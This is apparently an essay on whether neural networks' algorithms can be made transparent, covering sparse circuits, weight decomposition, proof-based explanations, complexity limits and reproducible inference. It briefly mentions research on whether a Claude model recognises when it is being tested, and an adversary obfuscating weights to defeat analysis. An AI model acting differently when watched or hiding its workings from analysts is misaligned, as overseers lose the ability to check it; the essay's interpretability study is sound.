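Suppose the signal is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with 2 opening brackets in 10 tokens averages 0.2, so the network correctly predicts two closing brackets. If the list grows to 40 tokens with no more opening brackets, the average drops to 0.05 and the network wrongly predicts one. A simple list with 1 opening bracket in 10 tokens averages 0.1, so the network correctly predicts one. But if the same list follows a 5-token comment containing 2 stray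 opening brackets, the average rises to 0.2 and the network wrongly predicts two.

Gao and colleagues used the circuit to design inputs of both kinds, and the model failed on both. This is good evidence of functional transparency, because knowing only that the model usually closed lists correctly would give no reason to expect these mistakes. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. Those models may also take an average, but other procedures could fail in the same way.

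The structural account of the bracket circuit is less complete than the one for strings. To get a simple description, the researchers left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, and rescaled two values to compensate for components they judged redundant. They chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day studying each by hand, so these examples don't show how readable a typical circuit is.

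In the less selective comparison across all the tasks, the circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one without the restriction on its weights) that predicted text equally well. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models.

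For a given total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes a model worse at predicting text. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of comparable ability, both to train and to use. Gao and colleagues have not found a way to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

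Their results add to the evidence against Duede's view that people can't know an algorithm that developed during training. But a readable sparse model doesn't make any existing dense model readable, because the sparse model is a different network.

Gao and colleagues made a preliminary attempt to connect a sparse model to a dense one by training the sparse model together with translations between the two models' activations. They changed the sparse model's value for the kind of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, which made the dense model much more likely to choose the other mark. This suggests where the dense model stores the kind of mark, but not the steps by which it uses that information.

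### Splitting the weights into parts

Much of the work on dense models studies activations. Researchers run a model on many texts and look for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to something recognisable. Goodfire, an interpretability company, gives the example of a feature for Paris. Finding this feature shows that the model represents Paris, but not how the model constructs or uses the feature.

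Activations also depend on the inputs that researchers choose. In the exclusive-or network, h2 is 0 in three of the four rows, so a record of those three wouldn't show what h2 is for. The weights determine what the network will do with any input, including those nobody has tried.

The difficulty is that a single weight in a dense network rarely means anything by itself. Parameter decomposition addresses this by splitting each table of weights into simpler tables that add up to the original. Suppose a layer computes two outputs from two inputs:

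- first output = 3 × x1 + x2
- second output = x1 + 3 × x2

We can split these weights into two parts. Part A adds 2 × (x1 + x2) to both outputs. Part B adds x1 − x2 to the first output and subtracts it from the second. When the inputs are equal, part B contributes nothing, and when they are opposite, such as 1 and −1, part A contributes nothing. If the layer only receives equal or opposite inputs, one part is enough to compute the outputs each time, even though all four original weights are in use.

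There are infinitely many other ways to split the same four weights. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, look for a split in which the network needs as few parts as possible for each input. They train a small extra network for each part to estimate how much that part matters for a given input. They then weaken the unimportant parts by random amounts and adjust the split until the weakening hardly changes the output.

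Weakening any combination of unimportant parts must leave the output unchanged. If one part adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the score the same, but removing only one changes it, so both parts count as important.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew, and it located those mechanisms in the weights. This provided structural transparency for those networks, but the tests didn't require the method to find an unknown algorithm.

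Decomposing a network's weights still depends partly on the choice of inputs, because the method uses a collection of inputs to judge which parts matter. If some weights matter only for inputs outside that collection, the method will treat them as unimportant. They remain in the decomposition, since the parts have to add up to the original weights, but researchers will have no reason to examine them.

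### A whole language model in parts

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) is probably the broadest account of a language model's weights as of late 2026. It decomposes every layer of a four-layer model with 67 million weights, trained on general text. It excludes the tables that convert tokens into activations and back, so it covers about 28 million weights.

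Their main change to the method was to search for the most damaging way to weaken the unimportant parts, instead of only weakening them by random amounts. This helps rule out a kind of cheating similar to the unlimited maps of Sutter and colleagues. Someone could invent one part for each training text that reproduces the model's output for that text alone, but the result would be a look-up table that reveals nothing about how the model works. Such parts would fail the test, because leaving some of the other texts' parts on would spoil the output.

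The decomposition uses about 10,000 parts, of which about 205 matter at any one token. Many have recognisable functions. For example, one responds to the word "it" and another to line breaks and the ends of texts. When the researchers made more parts available, the number in use stayed about the same, which suggests that the method wasn't just producing ever narrower parts.

Bushnaq and colleagues also found that a pair of parts spread over several attention heads did much of the job of attending to the previous token. Researchers often attribute this job to a single head, and this model had an obvious candidate. Removing the pair's contribution made attention to recent tokens collapse in every head where it had been strong or moderate. This is knowledge of structure, because we learn which weights do the job.

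The account is still far from complete. The model predicts text almost as well as the original when all its parts are switched on, but with only the parts judged important for each token, it does about as well as the original did after 8 to 12 per cent of its training. The parts judged unimportant must therefore together improve its predictions.

Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging way to weaken the model's unimportant parts, and a longer search found a much more damaging one. On a scale where 0 means no change, the model's predictions differed from the original ones by 0.83 after 20 search steps and by 40.2 after 320. They argue that an explanation needn't survive every such attack, because an attacker can exploit noise in parts that the model hardly uses. But they don't know how well explanations of single texts must resist these attacks before they can be combined into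 an explanation of the whole model.

In Creel's terms, this is partial structural transparency for nearly all of the model's layers and functional transparency for at most a few behaviours. To understand an algorithm, people need to know how its parts interact, as Creel said of the functions in a program, so a list of 10,000 clearly labelled parts isn't enough. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that they haven't yet explained these interactions and describe their explanations as incomplete.

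Others have tried to apply the idea to larger models or with less computation. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, demonstrate a version on Qwen-3-8B, a much larger language model. They tie each part to the features it reads or writes, which reduces the number of possible splits, and recover mechanisms behind a well-known circuit that completes sentences such as one in which Kristi gives a mango to Juana. Vigouroux and Sharkey, in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, recover only the parts that process chosen inputs, because decomposing a large model in full takes a vast amount of computation. A single catch-all part handles everything else, so by design most of the network may remain unexplained.

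### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

The number of labelled parts is a poor measure of how well people understand a network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) proposed converting an explanation of a network into a proof that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy. A better explanation should give a shorter proof and a guaranteed accuracy closer to the true one.

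They tried this on very small transformers trained to find the largest number in a list. There are 16,777,216 possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. Running the network on every list would prove exactly how accurate it is, without requiring any understanding of how it works.

Suppose a researcher thinks that the network gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies it. She could check that each number attracts more attention than every smaller one, which takes 2,016 comparisons, and that the network copies each of the 64 numbers correctly. If she can also put an upper limit on how much the other numbers interfere, she can guarantee a minimum accuracy without running the network on every list. If she is wrong about the algorithm, the checks will fail or the guarantee will be weak.

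Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding shortens proofs and that more faithful explanations give better guarantees. Proof length also has an advantage over fit alone as a way to judge an explanation. Any algorithm for a task can fit a network if there are no limits on how the two are mapped to each other, but a proof based on a look-up table would be very long because it would have to check every entry.

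The main obstacle was small errors with no pattern anyone could describe. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 effects, each of which could raise or lower a score by 0.01. If they are independent, they mostly cancel, typically changing the score by about 0.1. A proof has to allow for the worst case, where they all change the score in the same direction, for a total of 1. If the right answer leads by 0.5, the network will almost always be right, but the proof can't guarantee it. Gross and colleagues suggested settling for guarantees about typical cases. They also reported that the proofs hadn't taught them anything substantially new about the networks.

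*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats these proofs as a general test for explanations that researchers find by other methods, and cites later studies by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues that use such proofs. Parameter decomposition relies on a related idea, favouring short descriptions of the weights that each input needs. But Bushnaq and colleagues say they lack a principled measure of how simple a part's computation is, and that a short description of the weights isn't necessarily a short description of what the network does with them.

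Proof length also can't fully measure understanding. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* points out that compressing a file doesn't generally make it easier to understand. A computer might likewise find a very short proof that no person could follow. Transparency in Creel's sense is knowledge that people have, so a short proof would be evidence of it only if somebody understood why the proof worked.

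### Is full reverse engineering a realistic aim?

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering over the past year. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe, and measures progress on tasks that stand in for those problems.

Its leader, Neel Nanda, gave an example that December in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025). He cited Anthropic's work on whether its Claude Sonnet model recognises that people are testing it, in which a simple method had worked better than more complex ones. The method adds a chosen pattern to the model's activations to change its behaviour.

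Nanda had already lowered his expectations. Robert Wiblin's summary of their July 2025 interview suggests that it would help to identify 90 per cent of the concepts a model is using 90 per cent of the time, as long as other safety techniques cover what this misses.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay from the circuit-sparsity side, defends the original aim. It argues that researchers are finding simpler circuits and testing them more rigorously, and that knowing a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on in a model. The bracket circuit supports the second argument, because researchers used its mechanism to construct inputs that would fool the model.

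The Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks that ambitious researchers have historically put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with partly understanding incredibly complex ones. ARC released *AlgZoo*, a set of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights trained on simple algorithmic tasks, as a challenge to anyone who hopes for full understanding. According to a summary by 4o4-ai, the largest of these networks that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. ARC expects that networks with a few hundred weights will have to become easy to understand before anyone fully understands a model with billions.

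This is a problem for the ambitious side, but ARC's standard is demanding. A person who fails to meet it can still know the algorithm for one task, even without being able to account for everything the network does. The string circuit is an example, and it belongs to a model far larger than any of ARC's.

The two sides also disagree about whether people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise to new data, which nobody has yet shown either way. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that the whole project depends on the conjecture that they can. Gao and colleagues admit that the conjecture may fail, since capable models might perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. Success with quotation marks and brackets is weak evidence for the conjecture, because people can already write short programs for those tasks.

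The evidence so far supports Nanda's doubts that researchers will soon understand a whole large model. His more modest aim also fits Creel's view that the kind of transparency people need depends on the task. Someone who wants to change a model's behaviour, for example, may only need to find the right pattern in its activations.

But someone could list the concepts a model is using without knowing its algorithm, and the missing 10 per cent could matter more than its size suggests. In the exclusive-or network, someone who knew only about h1 would predict the output correctly in three of the four rows, but in the fourth they would predict 2 when the network outputs 0.

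## Could functional and structural opacity be removed in principle?

Creel grants that in principle someone could print out every case in a computer-aided proof and check the program line by line. She adds that for some programs this would take longer than a human life. Whether such a program is transparent in principle depends on what the phrase means, and people use it in at least three senses:

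- **No logical barrier.** Nothing in logic or mathematics prevents somebody from knowing the algorithm and how the weights carry it out.
- **Possible with unlimited time.** Some procedure is certain to find the answer after a finite number of steps, however many that is.
- **Possible for human minds.** A person could understand the answer within a lifetime, with the help of computers that people could actually build.

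The third sense is closest to Humphreys's essential opacity, which depends on the nature of the agent. A procedure that takes a trillion years can remove opacity in the second sense but not in the third.

### Checking every input

A language model with fixed weights and a maximum input length has only finitely many possible inputs, so anyone with unlimited time could run it on all of them. But if its vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible inputs of just 20 tokens. A computer that ran a billion billion of them every second would need about 3 × 10^68 years.

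Running the network on every possible input would produce a table that gives its input-output function but not its algorithm. With unlimited time, someone could also list every program no longer than the network's own, run each on every input for a fixed number of steps, and keep those whose outputs match. She could then swap intermediate values between runs, as researchers do with real circuits, and reject the programs that respond differently from the network. Several algorithms might survive, since more than one can fit the same network. More time wouldn't help her choose between them, because the choice would depend on what she meant by "the algorithm".

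People can't list every input when inputs vary continuously, but they can sometimes cover infinitely many of them with a few cases. For example, if each input to the exclusive-or network can be any number from 0 to 1, the output can't exceed 1, because it equals the sum of the inputs until that sum reaches 1, and then falls.

Software called a verifier answers such questions for larger networks. It takes a network, a range of inputs and a description of unsafe outputs, and determines whether any input in the range leads to an unsafe output (Hadad, Katz and Bassan 2026, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*). It can give an exact answer if the network is built from straight-line pieces, as the exclusive-or network is. In practice, verifiers often save time by calculating bounds on the outputs instead.

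Exact answers can take a very long time to compute. Small networks can compute AND, OR and NOT, so a larger one can represent any formula built from these operations. Asking whether any input of zeros and ones makes that network output 1 is the same as asking whether the formula can ever be true. This is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. A computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Verifying a network's behavior is at least as hard, because a fast verifier would also solve satisfiability quickly.

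### When a model can reread its own text

A forward pass always ends because it consists of a fixed number of operations. A general program may run forever, and this leads to a stronger limit than the amount of computation required. Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of the function a program computes, such as whether it always returns the average of its inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

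To see why, suppose a checker could determine whether any given program averages its inputs. For any program P, we could write a second program that runs P and then, if P finishes, averages its own inputs. This second program averages its inputs only if P finishes, so the checker would also determine whether P finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program. If one could, we could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts. Creel mentions this result in a footnote as a reason people may sometimes be unable to predict a system's output at all.

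A language model gets closer to a general program when it rereads what it writes. Each forward pass produces one token, which is added to the text the model reads in the next pass. A Turing machine has a small, fixed table of rules and an unlimited tape on which it reads and writes symbols. If a model can write and reread text without limit, its weights can serve as the table and its text as the tape. If such a model also followed written instructions without mistakes, it could run any program given to it as text. No procedure could then determine, for every starting text, whether the model would ever write the word "done", even though the weights never change and everyone can read them.

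Real models can reread only a limited amount of text. If a model sees at most 1,000 tokens at a time and always picks the token with the highest score, it can respond to at most about 10^4699 different texts. Once a text recurs, the model repeats itself forever. With unlimited time, someone could therefore work out whether it ever writes "done". Giving the model files to write in raises this number but doesn't make it infinite, because every real computer has limited memory.

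Undecidability is also weaker evidence of opacity than it seems. Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that works for every program, but people can still know what a particular program does, as they do with the weather program. More importantly, the theorem is about a program's input-output function, and people can know the algorithm and code without knowing everything about that function. The halving-and-tripling program, which stops when it reaches 1, is completely transparent both functionally and structurally, because anybody can learn its algorithm and code in a minute. Yet mathematicians have never proved that it stops for every starting number.

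### How hard is it to find a circuit?

Exhaustive search is infeasible for circuits too, because a network with 100 neurons has 2^100, or about 10^30, possible sets of neurons. A faster method might still exist, so Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how difficult the search has to be. They analyzed multi-layer perceptrons, the simple layered networks that also form part of every standard transformer. In the table, "hard" means at least as hard as satisfiability.

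| What a researcher looks for | For one given input | For every possible input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A set of neurons, up to a chosen size, that gives the network's output by itself | Hard | Harder still |
| A set of neurons, up to a chosen size, whose removal changes the output | Hard | Hard |
| A set of any size that gives the output by itself, including one neuron known to be essential to it | Fast | Unknown |

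The first problem becomes harder when the circuit has to work for every input, because even a correct answer is difficult to check. A researcher can check a circuit on one input by running it and comparing its output with the network's, but to check it on all inputs, she has to rule out a mistake on any of them. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a set of test examples often fail on others.

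The difficulty remains even if networks are kept shallow, if a circuit close to the smallest possible size is acceptable, or if the method only has to succeed with high probability. *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023), an earlier paper on abstract networks, likewise found that the difficulty would remain if every practical obstacle to studying a network disappeared.

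The problem in the last row is much easier. Suppose a network has 1,024 neurons. A researcher lists them and removes the first 512. If the output stays the same, she removes more, and if it changes, she restores some. By halving the range each time, she needs about ten tests to find a point where the output is still the same but removing the next neuron would change it. That neuron is essential to the circuit that remains, though the rest of the circuit may contain hundreds of neurons that do nothing useful.

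Checking every neuron separately doesn't guarantee a small circuit either. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a network that takes two inputs, x1 and x2, and combines the values of six components by exclusive-or. The network's output always equals x2. Component 1 computes x2, and components 2 and 3 both compute x1. These three give the right output because the two copies of x1 cancel. Removing any one of them makes the output wrong, so the circuit looks as small as it can be. But removing components 2 and 3 together leaves component 1, which gives the right output alone.

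Hadad and colleagues also use a verifier to check whether a proposed circuit's outputs can differ from the network's by more than a chosen amount when both receive the same input. For several image-recognition networks, they certified circuits for every input in a region around a given image. Circuits found by testing sample inputs could fail after tiny changes to an image. The certificates don't cover images outside the chosen regions, and they show that a circuit's outputs stay close to the network's without explaining how the circuit produces them.

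These results don't matter in the first two senses of "in principle", because every search would end eventually and a searcher with unlimited resources could find the smallest circuit. They do matter in the third sense, because people depend on computers to search networks too large to search by hand.

Even there, they are worst-case results. If satisfiability has no fast method, as most experts believe, they imply that no fast method works for every network, but training doesn't pick networks at random from all possible ones. Satisfiability itself is often manageable in practice, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest translating the one-input problems into it to use existing solvers. They accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but say that the evidence so far is against it.

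Their evidence is that current search methods often disagree with one another and return circuits that are unfaithful or too large, but that could be a fault of the methods. Researchers have also found small circuits in networks they trained to have few connections, so training can affect how difficult the search is. And a person may not need the smallest circuit, since a slightly larger one would serve just as well if its steps were easier to recognise.

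### Code that hides its workings

Computer security provides a reason to doubt that seeing all the code is enough. A login program can store a scrambled version of a password instead of the password itself, apply the same scrambling to whatever the user types, and compare the two. If the scrambling is practically impossible to reverse, a person can read every line without learning which password the program accepts. The reader can still see that the algorithm is to scramble and compare, so only one fact about the input-output function is hidden.

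Obfuscation can also hide the algorithm, by rewriting a program so that it gives the same outputs but people can't work out how the original worked. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports that most cryptographers believe a strong form, called indistinguishability obfuscation, is possible. The post describes it as preventing anyone with a realistic amount of computing time from learning more about the original algorithm than its inputs and outputs.

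The usual definition is narrower and requires that if two programs are the same size and compute the same function, nobody can feasibly tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. Suppose one program sorts lists of 1,000 numbers by insertion and another by merging, and a programmer pads the shorter one to the same size. If one of them is then obfuscated, a reader could have every instruction, run the code as often as she liked and know that it sorts, but she still couldn't tell which method the original used.

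Creel requires knowledge of the high-level rules, which obfuscation makes unavailable even to a reader who can follow the code one step at a time. The original method therefore still matters, even though one could argue that the obfuscated code now carries out a different, messier algorithm. The opacity also depends on who is reading the code, because the programmer who kept the original knows how the obfuscated version came about and why it works, unlike a stranger who has only the obfuscated version.

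With unlimited time, a reader could defeat the protection by obfuscating every possible program with every possible random choice and listing the programs that produce the code she has. In the third sense, though, obfuscation is a stronger obstacle than the results about circuits, because it provides a way to make difficult networks on purpose. The circuit results are worst-case results, which imply only that such networks exist.

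Training, by contrast, is designed to reduce error, and nobody has shown that it also scrambles the procedure it finds. The Alignment Research Center worries that an adversary could obfuscate a network's weights, and says that analysing the finished weights would then be hopeless in the worst case. It hopes to avoid this by tracking each new structure as it forms during training, much as the programmer in the example benefits from having kept the original.

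### Is there always a shorter description?

Using his test for sources of opacity, Søgaard argues that a network's inferences are opaque because of its size. If he is right, removing the opacity means finding a shorter description of the network. He expects shorter descriptions to leave out more, just as a half-page summary of *The Lord of the Rings* leaves out even more than a one-page summary. Søgaard proposes to measure how far a description departs from the original network, add a penalty for its length, and look for the description with the lowest total.

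Which description of a network is best depends on how heavily length counts against it. Suppose one description has 50,000 numbers and gets 1 per cent of outputs wrong, and another has 20 rules and gets 8 per cent wrong. If every 1,000 numbers or rules count as much as one percentage point of error, the first scores 51 and the second about 8, so the second is better because its score is lower. If it takes 10,000 to count as much as one point, the first is better, with a score of 6 against about 8. But no one can keep 50,000 numbers in mind, even when that description scores better. For human understanding, it would make more sense to set a maximum length first and then look for the most faithful description within it.

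The compromise can be severe. Søgaard notes that people can sometimes remove 95% of a network's weights with little loss of performance, but doing this to a network with a million weights still leaves 50,000. He is more encouraged by small networks trained to imitate large ones, which show that a large network's behaviour often has a much shorter description. However, like a readable sparse model, the small network is a different network and may use a different algorithm.

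Someone also has to check that the short description is correct. Deciding whether two logic circuits compute the same function is another problem with no known fast method, and Jordan (2013), in *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete*, proved that it remains hard even for circuits in which no step loses information. A single input on which two circuits give different outputs proves that they compute different functions, but there may be no comparably short proof that they compute the same one.

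Some functions have no short description, as we can show by counting. A function that takes three yes-or-no inputs and returns yes or no can give either answer for each of the 8 input combinations, so there are 2^8, or 256, such functions. If we write descriptions in binary digits, only 31 have fewer than five digits (counting the empty one). At most 31 of the 256 functions can therefore have a description that short, whatever language we use.

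The shortage gets worse as the number of inputs grows. With ten yes-or-no inputs, a function's whole table takes 1,024 digits to write out, and there are 2^1024 functions. Fewer than one in 16 million of them has a description of under 1,000 digits, so nearly all functions have no description much shorter than the table. Even someone with unlimited time couldn't find a short description, because none exists. This is a barrier in the first sense, although it only rules out knowing a short description, and someone could still know the table.

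A network's weights are already a far shorter description of its learned function than a table of its outputs would be. A billion weights of 16 digits each take up 16 billion digits, while a table covering all inputs of 20 tokens would have some 10^94 rows. It remains uncertain whether the function has a description short enough for a person to understand.

The counting argument also applies to weights, since most ways of setting a billion weights have no description much shorter than a list of the weights. But trained weights aren't chosen at random. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of AlphaZero, a network that learned board games without any training data. In principle, a short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a short seed for the random numbers used in training could reproduce every weight.

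This program would be a poor explanation of AlphaZero because it takes as long to run as training did and doesn't explain how the finished network chooses a move. For a language model, such a program would also have to contain the training text, which may be longer than the weights. A short description is therefore not necessarily useful, and the Center suggests combining several programs, with the longer ones taking less time to run.

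Something that needs a long description can also be easy to understand. A record of a million coin tosses has no short description, but "random tosses" covers everything of interest about it. Similarly, if a network has memorised 10,000 unrelated telephone numbers, the list can't be shortened by much, but the algorithm may simply be to find the name and return the number beside it. Knowing that algorithm would give people functional transparency, and they could treat the list as data. Incompressibility creates opacity only when the rules themselves can't be compressed, for example if a network handles thousands of situations in thousands of unrelated ways. Parts of a language model may be like that, and nobody knows how large those parts are.

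### The no-coincidence conjecture

The most developed reason for optimism comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who asked why mathematicians believe some statements they can't prove, such as that every digit appears equally often in π. If 3 made up 11 per cent of the digits instead of 10, it would be an outrageous coincidence, and mathematicians would expect a reason for it. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this expectation into a conjecture about circuits. A trained network predicts its training data far better than a random network would, and the Center believes the network's structure must explain this too.

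The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs. These circuits turn strings of 3n binary digits into strings of the same length. The surprising property, P, is that no input ending in n zeros has an output ending in n zeros.

For n = 10, the strings have 30 digits, and 1,048,576 of them end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle of all possible strings, each of these would have about a 1 in 1,024 chance of an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would expect about 1,024 such cases, and the chance of there being none would be about 1 in 10^445, or roughly e^(−2^n) for any n. But some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that swaps every 0 and 1 turns ten final zeros into ten ones.

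According to the conjecture, there is a fast checking program that receives a circuit together with a piece of advice, and that meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with property P, some reasonably short piece of advice makes the program accept the circuit. ("Reasonably short" means that its length grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size.)
- For 99 per cent of random circuits, no advice makes the program accept.

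The advice acts as an explanation of why the circuit has the property. It needn't be a proof, because the program may wrongly accept a few circuits that lack P. If the 99 per cent became 100, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists reject. Allowing some errors makes the conjecture much weaker.

The principle also doesn't imply that every oddity has a reason. Hilton, discussing the conjecture online, points out that 10 binary digits can specify 1,024 different possibilities. If each has a 1 per cent chance of happening, about ten of them will happen, and those need no explanation. The principle covers only coincidences too unlikely to arise in this way.

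Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. The Alignment Research Center suspects that, if true, it can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, though somebody might still find a checking program that appears to work. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that under an extra assumption the conjecture implies stronger versions of itself, so refuting one of those would mean that the original or the assumption is false. A more sceptical note by awestover, *refuting NCP*, suggests that such a principle should hold for compressible systems but not in general. Its attempted counterexamples concern earlier versions, so its objection to the current conjecture is only an intuition.

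Progress on real explanations has been slow. In its later account of its research, the Alignment Research Center admits that it doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of identifying structure and using it as advice, and says that continued failure would be a "huge red flag". It has also said that it might change direction if the conjecture proved false.

The conjecture offers hope that networks have explanations, but little hope of transparency in the third sense. It implies that advice exists, but people might be unable to find or understand it, so even a proof would leave much of the opacity in place. For example, the advice for an obfuscated circuit could include the original circuit and the random choices made in obfuscating it. The checking program could repeat the obfuscation and confirm the match, but a person who had only the obfuscated circuit might never discover what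 to write. The advice also doesn't have to be readable. The Alignment Research Center isn't looking for explanations that people can understand, because it doesn't think it safe to assume that the structures that matter for safety will be understandable. It expects the advice to be roughly as long as the circuit, which for a network with billions of weights is far more than a person could take in.

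### Different in kind, or only larger?

Creel thinks that part of the opacity of complex systems can't be eliminated, because the factors behind a machine's classifications differ from the reasons people give in kind as well as in scale. Even a complete list of these factors would explain little to us. Søgaard disagrees. He thinks that a unit that combines a few inputs is no more mysterious than momentum, and that size is the only obstacle to removing the opacity.

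Several networks that people have come to understand support Søgaard's view. One adds by turning numbers into angles, and another detects nested lists by averaging brackets. People don't normally do these tasks this way, but they understood both procedures after some study. These networks and circuits were small, however, and researchers already had the mathematics they needed to describe them.

The two views are also closer than they look, because the length of a description depends on which concepts the reader has. Suppose a network has 20 yes-or-no inputs and outputs 1 when an odd number of them are yes. Someone who knows what "odd" means can describe it in a sentence, while someone who could only list the combinations that give 1 would need 524,288 entries. The network's criteria would seem endless and arbitrary to that person until they learned the concept of an odd number. What Creel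 calls a difference in kind may often arise because the description is long in our concepts, though it would be short in others.

If a network uses concepts that people lack, whether its opacity can be removed for human minds depends on whether people can learn those concepts. Scientists have often had to invent new concepts, such as momentum. But a concept that takes thousands of conditions to define would bring back the problem of size, and no theorem guarantees that people can learn the concepts a network needs.

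Part of Creel's point would still hold even if functional and structural opacity could be removed. The doctors in the relapse example would then understand their network completely, but they could still refuse to call its output a reason for treatment. A better description of the network can't provide a medical justification if the medical facts are unknown.

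## Can a particular run of a network be fully recorded and repeated?

Run transparency looks like the easiest of Creel's three kinds to get for neural networks, because a computer can save every value in a forward pass. But saving them all can take a lot of storage. If a network has 100 layers that each produce 10,000 two-byte values per token, a 1,000-token answer produces 2 gigabytes of values, although its text takes up only a few kilobytes.

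Saving whatever determined the values computed during a run takes much less storage than saving the values themselves, which can be recomputed when somebody needs them. This works only if the second run does exactly what the first one did.

### What a complete record contains

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, specify a language model's run by its architecture and weights, its numerical precision, its sampling settings and its random seed. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, adds what a provider puts into the model's input without showing the user. With the machine included, a complete record of one response would contain:

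- the exact version of the weights, and the number format they are in, since providers often round weights to fewer digits to save money
- the full input, including earlier messages, hidden instructions from the provider, and anything that tools such as a web search returned
- the sampling settings and the random seed
- the software, including the compiler that translated it into machine code
- the type and number of chips, and any faults they had during the run
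- the other requests that the server processed in the same batch

The network scores every possible next token. Separate code then converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token, a step called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how often the code draws unlikely tokens, and at temperature 0 it always takes the token with the highest score. Computers produce "random" numbers by a fixed procedure that starts from a number called the seed, so the same seed gives the same draws. Random sampling therefore doesn't prevent an answer from being repeated if someone kept the seed.

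The batch is a less obvious item to record. It includes other people's requests, which have nothing to do with the question but can affect the result because of the way computers round numbers.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most of the numbers in a network with a limited number of significant digits, so the order in which they are added can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, because the stored sum has too few digits to include the 0.1, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, uses this example and a less extreme one, in which adding eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals, although their exact sum is 0.

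This doesn't explain why a server would add the same numbers in different orders. A common explanation was that the many cores of a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most networks, finish their work at unpredictable times. To test this, the researchers multiplied the same two tables of numbers on a GPU 1,000 times and got an identical result every time.

They traced the problem to the size of the batch. A server processes requests from many users together, and the number of requests affects how its code divides the additions among the cores. In a large batch, each core can do all the additions for one request. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so several cores split a single sum and then combine their results.

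Suppose a machine rounds every result to three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4. One core adding from left to right gets 1004, rounds it to 1000, and does the same with each remaining 4, so its total is 1000. If two cores share the work, one adds 1000 and 4 and rounds the result to 1000, while the other adds 4 and 4 and gets 8. The sum of their results is 1008, which rounds to 1010.

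The batch can have a larger effect in some models. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to only a few of its parts, and each part can handle only a limited number of tokens at once. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the parts that process one user's token can therefore depend on what other users' texts contain.

A tiny difference in rounding is usually harmless, but it can change which token a model picks when two tokens have nearly equal scores. For example, a model might have written "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in", with "Queens" scoring 20.31 and "New" scoring 20.30. If rounding raises the second score to 20.32, the model writes "New" instead. That word becomes part of the input to the next forward pass, so the two runs continue from different texts, and there is no reason to expect them to agree again.

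Researchers at Thinking Machines gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large mixture-of-experts model, 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are correct, so someone who read only one answer would have no reason to suspect that the others differed.

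The fix was to rewrite the code for three operations so that it adds numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. When the input is long, for example, the new code cuts a sum into pieces of a fixed length, whereas the old code chose the number of pieces to keep the cores busy. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical.

The researchers measured how much the new code slowed a smaller model, Qwen-3-8B. One GPU took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with the usual software and 55 seconds with the new code, which they later reduced to 42. They hadn't tried hard to make the code fast, so it could probably run faster. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a similar result for another serving program. In 50 trials, some tests gave as many as 18 different outputs in the normal mode, but every test gave just one in the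 deterministic mode.

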